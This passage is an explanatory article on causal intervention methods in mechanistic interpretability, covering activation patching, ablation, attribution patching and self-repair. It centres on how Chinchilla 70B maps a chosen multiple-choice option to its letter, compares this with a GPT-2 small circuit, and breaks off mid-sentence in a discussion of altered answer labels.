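# Causal intervention studies on language models of 70 billion parameters and more

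## What is an intervention on a language model, and why does size matter?

A causal intervention on a language model is an experiment on the model's internal computation. While the model processes a text, a researcher replaces or removes some of the numbers it has computed, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. A change in the output is evidence that the altered part contributed to it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's components produce its behaviour.

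Most detailed results of this kind come from small models. The standard example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), though some papers count 124 million. Since 2023, several groups have run similar experiments on models hundreds or thousands of times that size, mainly Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion.

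### From tokens to logits

All of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is any vector that a part of the model produces while it processes a text.

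A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking dot products, and the softmax function converts these match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then sums the values, each multiplied by its weight, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "Mary", its output comes mostly from the value vector there, and researchers say that the head attends to "Mary". The MLP transforms the vector at each position without any input from the other positions.

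After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. For Chinchilla, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write this out in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, roughly as

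logits = unembedding × (sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) / RMS,

where RMS is a factor that rescales the final vector to a standard size. As long as a researcher holds that factor fixed, every head and every MLP has its own additive share in every logit.

### Three runs and a score

Activation patching, the main technique, replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on a different text. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher first runs the model on a clean text, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted text, "The Colosseum is in", to get an output for comparison. The third run also uses the corrupted text, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one stored from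 the clean run. The numbers below are an invented example for a patch to a single attention head.

| Run (invented numbers) | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 10.5 | 2 |

The patch moved the difference from −4 to 2, and fully restoring the clean behaviour would have moved it to 6. Zhang and Nanda's normalised score is therefore (2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.6, where 0 means no restoration and 1 means full restoration. Repeating the third run for every component shows which ones matter.

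Such a map depends on the pair of texts. Both sentences above are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so components that handle only the language or the topic carry much the same information in both runs and don't show up in the map. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the contrasting example of patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, which would pick out the components that track the language and could miss the ones that recall the city.

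The example patches clean activations into a corrupted run to restore the behaviour ("denoising" in the literature). A researcher can also patch corrupted activations into a clean run to damage it ("noising"). Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and damaging tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give very different results. If an answer requires heads A and B together, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B still carries the wrong information, whereas damaging either head breaks the answer. If either head suffices by itself, restoring either one repairs the answer, but damaging A alone leaves it intact because B still works. Restoring can also miss earlier parts of the mechanism. A late component's clean activation already reflects the clean outputs of everything before it, so patching that one component can repair the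 answer while all the earlier ones stay corrupted. The method may therefore find a cross-section of the mechanism and miss the components that feed it. Lieberum and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work on Chinchilla.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output, and methods differ in what they substitute. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but the component may never produce zero, and later components may depend on its usual average. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the GPT-2 small study described below, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy in practice. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of texts. This erases whatever varies across the set (such as which name a head is copying) and keeps what is constant (that it is copying a name at all). Resampling ablation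 substitutes the component's activation on another text of the same kind, so the component carries specific but wrong information. This is the same as activation patching in the damaging direction, although Lieberum and colleagues also use "resampling ablation" for swaps that they score by the answer to the second text.

The method of corrupting a text affects the results. Some earlier studies added random noise to the vectors of the text's key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping those tokens for similar ones, testing both methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a peak of importance in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping tokens instead.

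### Direct effect, total effect and backup behaviour

In the invented example, patching the head raised the logit difference by 6 points. This is the head's total effect, because every later head and MLP recomputed its output from the altered residual stream. If the head's own contribution to the logits accounted for 1 of those points and the response of later components for the other 5, its direct effect would be 1 point. Direct effects take little compute to measure. Because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, Lieberum and colleagues could multiply each component's output by the unembedding and get all the direct effects from one ordinary run per text. This method misses any component that affects the logits only through later components.

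Path patching tests the connections between components. To patch only the connection from component A to a later component B, a researcher subtracts A's original output from B's input and adds A's output from the other text. Only B receives the altered input from A. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to distinguish direct from indirect influence. They used a slightly looser definition of "direct", which allows the signal to pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

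A component with a low total effect may still contribute to the output, because later components can compensate when a researcher patches or removes it. This is called backup behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 points to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.9, so the head's effect would still be detectable but greatly understated.

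With enough patching results, a researcher can propose a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. A researcher can also make a more abstract claim about which algorithm the model follows, and test it with interchange interventions, another name for activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the patched model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. If the predictions are correct in 180 of 200 swaps, the IIA is 0.9.

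Many studies swap only a low-rank subspace, a few directions in activation space that carry the information of interest. They often find those directions by training, which can introduce error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this method with swapping whole vectors. Patching whole vectors kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were held fixed, whereas the learned swap had effects outside its intended route, largely through changes in the attention weights. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a learned subspace is therefore weaker evidence than the same IIA from a whole-vector swap, which involves no training.

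### The baseline: a circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences with two names in them, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. They used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found three "name mover" heads, which attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Four other heads alter the name movers' queries so that they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and these four depend on heads that detect the repetition of "John". Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

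"Localized" here means that the model kept 87% of its logit difference when the team mean-ablated every head outside a circuit of 26 heads, each at particular token positions. The circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of head and position, but that figure makes it look somewhat smaller than it is, since 26 of 144 heads is 18%, and the MLPs stayed in place throughout. The account was also incomplete. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying, and a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 points. Finding the circuit also took a lot of manual work. When Zhang and Nanda patched the same model's heads one at a time, they detected at most one of the three name movers. The baseline for judging larger models is therefore a short list of heads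 that suffices for most of one narrow task, on sentences built from 15 templates.

### What size costs

Patching needs a separate run for every component on every text. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP. Counting each head and each MLP as one component at a single token position gives 5,200 components, so patching them all takes 5,200 runs per text.

| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
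|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 12 × 12 = 144 | 80 × 64 = 5,120 |
| MLPs | 12 | 80 |
| Components | 156 | 5,200 |
| Patched runs on 128 prompts | 19,968 | 665,600 |

That is 33 times as many runs, and each run also takes more compute. If the compute for a run grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one run of Chinchilla takes about 600 times as much as one run of GPT-2 small, and the whole sweep takes about 20,000 times as much. Finer-grained patching requires still more runs. Patching each position of a 100-token prompt separately would take 66.6 million runs, and path patching has more than 13 million connections to test, even at a single position. Individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, are too numerous to patch one by one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately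 at each position.

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by using gradients to estimate the effects of patching. A gradient gives the slope of the output score with respect to every number inside the model, and a single backward pass computes it. The estimated effect of patching a component is the difference between its activations on the two texts, multiplied by the gradient: (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, where a is the activation in the run under study, a′ is the activation from the other text and M is the score, such as a logit difference. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component, and researchers can then run exact patching on only the components with the largest estimated effects. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole swap. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the estimate is far too low. In the first, an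 attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, so the slope is nearly zero even though a full swap would change the weight a great deal. In the second, a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel, so a small error in either can make a sizeable total effect look negligible. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly to address the first problem. To address the second, it repeats the backward pass, setting a different layer's gradient to zero each time.

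The remaining error varies widely with the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked the estimates for the five most important components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects for the indirect-object task and 53% for factual recall. A second-order correction reduced the first figure to 3.5% but barely changed the second. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use a small sample of exact patches to adjust the remaining estimates, and report gains on models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects (r = 0.089) in a model that controls robots. None of these tests used a model of 70 billion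 parameters or more. At that size, the gradient method is a reasonable way to shortlist components, but a component's absence from the shortlist is poor evidence that it has no effect.

### Why not stay with small models?

Smaller models lack some abilities, and researchers cannot find the mechanism of a behaviour that a model does not show. Of the three Chinchilla models that Lieberum and colleagues tested, only the largest could name the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question. They caution that this skill probably appears only at larger sizes because such questions are rare in the training text, rather than because it is hard for a network to learn. The size at which an ability appears may therefore differ considerably between model families.

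The other reason size matters is that findings from small models may hold only for small models. Evidence on this has been thin because few people have looked. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a broad exam of four-option questions on which guessing scores 25%. Stronger open models existed by then, and the survey attributes researchers' limited use of them partly to the difficulty of running them. The baseline circuit gave an early reason to doubt that small-model findings carry over fully to larger models. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in the same family, they again found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names.

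## How does Chinchilla 70B turn a chosen answer into a letter?

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then output that option's letter. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the components of Chinchilla 70B that convert an already chosen option into A, B, C or D, leaving aside how the model retrieves the knowledge it needs. This conversion is a narrow, rule-like task, the kind on which circuit analysis had succeeded in small models.

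### Only the largest model can name the letter

The team tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, whose roughly 16,000 questions range from high school biology to professional accounting. Five solved examples preceded each question. The team scored the answers once by the letter and once by the text of the correct option. Random guessing would score 25% by either method.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
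|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model does somewhat better than chance when answering by text but hardly better when answering by letter. It seems to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to match it to a letter. A six-point gap is weak evidence for this interpretation, and the team supported it with a synthetic task that needs no knowledge. A typical question asks which option corresponds to "concent", and the four options are word fragments, including "concent" itself. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if they had spread their probability evenly over the four letters. They put their probability on A, B, C and D, as the format requires, but could not tell which was correct.

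The team also reports that Chinchilla 70B uses largely the same components on the synthetic task as on MMLU, though the team published no figures for the comparison. If this is right, these components handle letters in general rather than facts about any one subject.

The circuit analysis used six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla 70B does particularly well. The prompts contain no solved examples and all have the same layout. An invented example would start with an introductory line about a knowledgeable AI, followed by the question "Which planet is largest?", the lines "(A) Mars", "(B) Venus", "(C) Jupiter" and "(D) Mercury", and finally "Answer: (". The open bracket makes the bare letter "C" the natural next token. Without it, the model would have spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter.

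### Measuring every component in one run

The search began at the output. A component that helps to produce the letter at the very end must have a direct effect on the logits. For a head or MLP whose output at the last position on prompt p is f(p), the contribution to the logits is

Δ(p) = W_U f(p) / RMS(p),

where W_U is the unembedding and RMS(p) is the rescaling factor from that run. Lieberum and colleagues kept only the four entries of Δ(p) for A, B, C and D, and subtracted their average:

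net(p) = Δ_ABCD(p) − mean(Δ_ABCD(p)).

A component's score is the entry of net(p) for the correct letter. Suppose C is correct and a head adds 3 to the logit of C and 1 to the logit of each other letter. The average is 1.5, so the head's net contribution is 1.5 to C and −0.5 to each of A, B and D. A head that adds 3 to all four logits gets a score of 0, although it makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would have given this head a positive score. The team found several such components while exploring, but left them out because it wanted to know how the model picks one letter over the others.

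All the outputs f(p) for a prompt come from a single forward pass, so the 128 prompts took 128 runs instead of 665,600. The shortcut depends on holding RMS(p) fixed. According to the team, patching a single component usually changes RMS(p) little, because the last few layers contribute most of it. Zero-ablating components in those layers could make the approximation fail.

Direct effects were concentrated in a few components, with a long tail of small ones. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), under 1% of the 5,200 heads and MLPs at the last position, account for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. This sum excludes components that consistently lower the correct letter's logit, so the 80% is not a share of the final logit.

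The 13 MLPs are surprisingly specialised. Most contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and contribute little or even do harm for other letters. But each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and treating the layer as one component does not show which of them are responsible.

### Patching the 45 components together

To check the list, the team ran Chinchilla on one question and replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from a second question. It then scored the output against the second question's correct letter. For example, if the model was given the planet question and the patch came from a question whose answer is A, the score measured how well the patched model answered "A". For comparison, the team ran the second question without a patch and scored the output against its own correct letter and against a letter from an unrelated question.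 With 128 prompts per letter, patching the 45 components recovered most of the loss and most of the accuracy.

Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit in GPT-2 small, but this test left the other 5,155 components in place. Those components still processed the original question, so the 45 patched ones had to override whatever the rest wrote about its answer. Success was still fairly likely in advance, because the team had chosen the 45 for writing most of the letter signal to the logits, and replacing them replaces most of that signal. The test shows that the rest of the model doesn't cancel the replacement. It doesn't show where the model chooses the answer, because the patched activations already contain the finished choice.

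### Where the 32 heads attend

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by the positions they attend to from the end of the prompt. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because a head can put a large weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing from it. They found four rough classes, with some heads falling between them.

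| Class of head | Attention from the last position |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | To the letter of the correct option |
| Uniform | Roughly equal to all four letters |
| Single letter | Mostly to one fixed letter |
| Amplification | To the last few tokens of the prompt |

The correct letter heads are the natural candidates for a general mechanism, and one of them, L40 H62 (layer 40, head 62), has the largest direct effect of any head. The amplification heads sit late in the network and attend to the end of the prompt. Their name reflects the team's guess that they strengthen information that is already there.

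Most single-letter heads behave much the same whichever option is correct, so one such head can't implement a general rule by itself. A head that attends to "A" reads from a position before all the options, where the model cannot yet have worked out which one is correct. The letter D is a partial exception, because the model has already processed the other three options and could infer D by elimination. Several single-letter heads together might still implement a general rule.

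The 32 heads attend to the letters and not to the options' text. This rules out the hypothesis that the model copies the label "C" onto the word "Jupiter" and later attends to "Jupiter" to retrieve the label, which would resemble a well-known mechanism by which small models continue repeated text. The position of "C" also can't contain the information that its option reads "Jupiter", because the word comes after the letter and attention only runs backwards. So it seems likely that earlier components have already identified the right option and that the correct letter heads only fetch its letter.

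Lieberum and colleagues describe an alternative to this conclusion, in which a head could find the correct letter without any earlier component passing the choice to the last position. The head would give no attention to a letter if the correct option had already appeared. Otherwise, it would give a letter more attention the more wrong options came before it. In the planet example, A has no wrong options before it, B has one and C has two, while D gets no attention because "Jupiter" has already appeared, so the head attends most to C. They think some version of this may operate in L30 H45.

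### Working back from the letter

The team next used path patching on the connections into the correct letter heads' queries to find what directs these heads' attention. They replaced each earlier component's output at the last position with its output from another question, and let the change reach only the query of one correct letter head. They then recorded whether that head's attention moved to the letter that was correct in the other question.

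Head L24 H18 had the strongest and most consistent effect. L24 H18, L19 H51 and L26 H20 attend from the end of the prompt to the last tokens of the correct option's text, "Jupiter" in the example. The team calls these heads content gatherers. They sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. Three more heads with strong effects, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, attend mostly to the final two tokens and may clean up or strengthen the content gatherers' output.

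Attention head L24 H18 shows why measuring direct effects alone isn't enough. Its direct effect is small, but its total effect clearly stands out when the head is patched by itself. This is because, as path patching shows, the head affects the output mainly by changing where the correct letter heads attend.

A correct letter head that attends to "C" must also raise the logit of "C". Its output depends on the vector at that position and on the head's fixed value and output matrices. The team combined these matrices with the unembedding to calculate how much a head would raise a letter's logit if it attended only to that letter's position. They applied this calculation to the residual stream at successive layers and found that the letter signal grows steadily with depth. They also applied it to individual components and found that nearly all of the signal comes from MLPs, mostly after layer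 15, though the first attention layer may also contribute.

Many MLPs help record which letter a token is, and their contributions differ from one correct letter head to another, so the heads do not all read the letter from the same subspace. The MLPs write the same thing whether or not the letter is the right answer, which is consistent with their only recording that a token is, for example, a "C". The evidence for the MLPs' role is weaker than for the content gatherers' because the team calculated the MLPs' contributions from weights and stored activations and did not patch the MLPs to confirm them.

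In the proposed route for the planet question, MLPs write each letter's identity at that letter's position. After the model has read all the options, the content gatherers move information from "Jupiter" to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the query of the correct letter heads. This query seems to encode the right option's approximate place in the list. It matches the key at "C", the correct letter heads copy that letter to the output, and amplification heads may strengthen it further.

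Lieberum and colleagues mark several of these connections as hypotheses. They do not know how an option's meaning collects at its last token, how the content gatherers' queries arise, or whether the MLPs that write letter identity also produce the keys. They guess that a content gatherer's query is a compressed form of the question, which only has to match the option most like it. If so, much of the question answering happens in parts of the model that they did not trace.

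Nanda, a co-author but not one of the main contributors, wrote in a post introducing the paper that the standard techniques "basically continued to work" at 70 billion parameters. He also described severe infrastructure problems and many months of manual work. His claim holds for the methods themselves, since direct effects, attention patterns and path patching all gave usable results and agreed on L24 H18. The agreement is much worse for the effects of patching components one by one.

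### Where the measurements disagree

Selecting components by high direct effect alone can produce false positives, because later components may cancel what an earlier one writes. To keep only those that also have a high total effect, the team patched each of the 45 components separately and measured the net change in the logit of the correct letter for the question that supplied the activation.

Total effects tracked direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation. The shortfall is larger than the plain comparison suggests, because a direct effect counts only what the component writes on the new question, whereas a patch also removes what it wrote on the old one. For example, the invented head adds a net 1.5 to the correct letter and −0.5 to each of the others. Patching it from a question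 with answer C into a question with answer A changes its contribution to the letter C from −0.5 to 1.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the total effect would be 2, a third more than the direct effect of 1.5.

Effects also varied widely across prompts. Over 1,024 prompts, L30 H26 had a median total effect of zero but a considerable effect on some of them. Nearly all of the 45 components had a negative total effect on prompts where B was correct. Patching in a component from such a prompt made B less likely relative to the other letters, and the team could not explain why.

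Given these results, Lieberum and colleagues selected the 45 components by direct effect and did not filter them by total effect. The evidence that the components matter comes from patching them all at once. This is sound evidence for the group, but it can't show that each component belongs in it.

### Does backup behaviour explain the anomalies?

The team suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the results of single patches. The closest evidence comes from a smaller model, Chinchilla 7B. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of whole layers with outputs from other prompts. They measured every layer's direct effect before and after each replacement.

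For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. If components only passed information forward, the reduction should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation would also harm the layers that depend on the ablated one. The measurements showed that later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading token, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was gone. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite, but by layer 23 of 32, the MLPs accounted for nearly all of the response.

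Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads in GPT-2 arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla 7B result counts against this as a general explanation, since that model was trained without dropout. The result also makes compensation in Chinchilla 70B quite plausible, because the two models share an architecture and a training method.

But McGrath and colleagues removed the signal for an answer and saw other components supply it again, whereas Lieberum and colleagues inserted the signal for a new answer while the model was processing an old one. Backup heads might then restore the old letter, but this would barely affect the reported score. If they raised the logit of the old letter, A, by 1 point, the average logit of the four letters would rise by 0.25, and the net logit of the new letter, C, would fall by only that much.

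The late MLPs are a better candidate. If in the 70B model they also push down strongly promoted letters, they would weaken the effects of the most powerful components the most, which fits the low total effects of the top two. The 70B team similarly guessed that later layers calibrate the model's confidence, but did not test it.

Backup behaviour can account for some of the variation between prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models from several families on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the model compensated, which they call self-repair. Later components partly compensated for many heads, by an amount that varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens they overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

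To explain the results for B, backup behaviour would have to overcorrect in that way on average, in nearly all 45 components, and for that letter only. In Chinchilla 7B, the average response stayed below 100% at every layer past the thirteenth. Backup behaviour is therefore a poor explanation of the B results, at least in any form that researchers have measured.

Rushing and Nanda also found that some apparent repair comes from the rescaling factor, which the direct-effect formula holds fixed. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, and no later head or MLP responds, the logit changes by

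(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream shortens the vector, so S′ is smaller than S and all the remaining logits grow. If S/S′ is 1.02, a logit of 15 grows by 0.3, as much as many heads contribute in total. They estimate that this mechanism may produce around 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Lieberum and colleagues name the fixed factor as one possible source of their mismatch. It probably matters less for them, because a common rescaling only stretches the differences between the four letters' logits, which are smaller than the logits themselves.

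A newer account questions whether ablation triggers a repair at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much each of a set of later directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions fell close to a straight line,

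E(λ) = own + γλ,

for 68 of the 81 directions they tested. A backup that switches on when a signal disappears would stay flat and then jump. In 52 of the 68 cases γ was negative, which means that the direction pulls against the signal all the time and pulls less as the signal weakens. What looks like repair is then the release of a standing counterweight.

If Chinchilla 70B works this way, the low total effects of its top components reflect normal processing rather than a side effect of patching. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions for having a readable link to words for truth and falsehood, so the count reveals little about components in general. They also claim a single mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, and trace at most 4.5% of the response they audited to rescaling. They tested no models near 70 billion parameters.

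### Hidden interactions between patched components

All these accounts concern what later components do in response to a patch. A more general difficulty is that the effect of patching one component depends on the state of all the others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what this does to patching scores. If the damaging score measures the fall in the output score and the restoring score the rise, then

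damaging score = restoring score + interaction,

where the interaction is

Y(clean) − Y(clean, component corrupted) − Y(corrupted, component restored) + Y(corrupted),

and Y is the output score of each run. The interaction is zero if the component adds the same amount whatever the rest of the model is processing.

The main case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, studied on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The corrupted sentences had new names in place of the originals, and no name appeared twice.

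| Head in GPT-2 small | Restoring score | Damaging score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, copies the correct name | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L5H5, helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7, works against the correct name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the highest restoring score of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by damaging score, since other heads supply the name when L9H9 is damaged. Damaging L5H5 breaks the circuit, but restoring it has almost no effect in a sentence where no name repeats and the later heads receive none of the other information they need. Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51, which rose to 0.92 when the corrupted sentences just swapped the two names.

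The paper also shows mathematically that the interaction depends on how far apart the two runs' activations are and on how nonlinear the rest of the model is. Pairs of similar texts should therefore give small interactions. Lieberum and colleagues sampled their paired questions independently, so the pairs differed in wording and length as well as in the correct letter, which makes large interactions likely.

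The team also scored its patches in the restoring direction, which can hide components like L5H5. L24 H18 still appeared, probably because every prompt contains the same four letters, so a restored query always has matching keys. This does not apply to earlier components that depend on the particular question. The early part of the circuit may therefore be missing partly because of the patching direction, as well as the team's limited time.

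Interactions are even harder to predict for groups of components, because a group can help or harm the same answer depending on which other components are active. In GPT-2 small, ablating all the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. As a result, on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than removing only the 26 circuit heads.

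Such an interaction could account for the B results. Each component may lower B when patched alone into a run that is processing another answer, while all 45 together produce B correctly. The joint patch covered all four letters and did recover most of the model's performance. But the interaction is defined as whatever the separate effects leave unexplained, so any mismatch between single and joint patches counts as one. This does not identify the components responsible or show why B differs from A, C and D. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report no result for Chinchilla. Their case study uses GPT-2 small, and the other models in their comparison of rankings include Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, both less than a hundredth of Chinchilla 70B's size.

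A direct test on Chinchilla would take little compute by the standards of the original study. Patching each of the 45 components in the damaging direction on 128 prompts would take 5,760 runs and measure how each one interacts with the rest of the model. Patching every pair of them would take 126,720 runs, about a fifth of a full single-component sweep, and would show which components change each other's effect on B. Lieberum and colleagues reported neither measurement.

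## Does that explanation hold for other labels and other models?

In the proposed explanation for Chinchilla 70B, the query of a correct letter head encodes the right option's approximate position in the list and matches the key at that option's letter. A head that selected options only by position, such as "the third item", would work just as well if the labels were O, E, B and P. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the heads work this way by decomposing the queries and keys and then changing the labels. Other researchers have since studied how open models answer multiple-choice questions, in a few cases at 70 billion parameters.

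### Which part of the match identifies the answer?

The Chinchilla team collected the query at the last position and the keys at the four letters for 1,024 prompts, and divided each vector into two parts:

q = q_μ + q_δ

k = k_μ + k_δ

Here q_μ and k_μ are averages over the whole set, and q_δ and k_δ are what remains for a particular prompt (and, for a key, a particular letter). The match score then becomes a sum of four terms:

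q · k = q_μ · k_μ + q_δ · k_μ + q_μ · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ

The average key is the same at all four letters, so the first two terms can't favour one letter over another. The third term can differ between letters, but its query is the same in every prompt, so it could favour the right answer only if the keys indicated which option is correct. The fourth term compares the part of the query specific to this prompt with the part of the key specific to each letter. In the invented example below, C is correct.

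| Term (invented numbers) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q_μ · k_μ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| q_δ · k_μ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q_μ · k_δ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| q_δ · k_δ | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Match score | 5.2 | 4.9 | 9 | 4.9 |

In every correct letter head, only the fourth term identified the right answer when averaged over 256 prompts for each correct letter. This is evidence against the alternative that a head finds the answer from the keys alone, by checking whether the correct option has already appeared. That mechanism needs no information from the end of the prompt, so it would show up in the third term. The result doesn't settle whether L30 H45 works this way, as the team suspected, because they had put that head in a miscellaneous group outside the correct letter heads.

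The average query, q_μ, probably matches any option label, whether or not that option is right. The team guesses this because these heads attend to almost nothing except the labels.

### Three dimensions are enough for A, B, C and D

The team next applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the variation in a set of vectors they account for. In each head, three directions captured 65–80% of the variance of the pooled q_δ and k_δ vectors. For the values, which the team did not centre first, three directions captured 80–90%.

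Discarding everything outside these directions did no measurable harm on ordinary questions. The heads' direct effects stayed about the same with the reduced queries, keys and values. In a second test, the team ran the model on one question, took the query and the letter keys from another, kept only the three directions, and worked out where the heads would then attend. Patching in this attention pattern at the last position moved the output towards the second question's answer as much as the pattern from the full vectors did. (Neither version recovered as much performance as patching all 45 components, since the patch altered only the correct letter heads.)

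When the three directions in head L40 H62 are plotted, the keys form four tight clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer lie in the same direction as the matching keys. The queries are more spread out, which the team thinks may reflect the model's uncertainty about the answer. The letters are less cleanly separated than they appear in the plot, because in every correct letter head the cluster centres for at least two letters overlapped considerably.

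The number three is unsurprising. Every prompt supplies one key for each letter, so the four cluster centres average to zero after centring, and four such points always fit into three dimensions. The compression does show that the remaining 20–35% of the variance plays no noticeable part in choosing among the four letters. It does not show what the clusters represent, because the second item is also the one labelled B in every ordinary prompt.

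### What happens when the labels change

To separate these meanings, Lieberum and colleagues repeated the attention patch on altered prompts, using the three directions they had found with A, B, C and D. The results didn't change significantly when they replaced the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons, or when they removed the introductory line about a knowledgeable AI, so the feature doesn't depend on the exact layout.

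When the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the patch recovered only a third to half of the loss, a mixed result. The three directions should have worked about as well as before if they encoded only position in the list, and should have been nearly useless if they encoded only the letters A to D.

The test with 1, 2, 3 and 4 is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did poorly on these prompts even without a patch. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing there. In a brief inspection, the values at the numbers looked intact but the heads barely attended to them, so the matching had probably failed rather than the copying. The prompts also differed in more than their labels, because the team had to write "1:" instead of "(1)" and change the closing words. The team also had to count several spellings of each answer because the model divided its probability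 among them.

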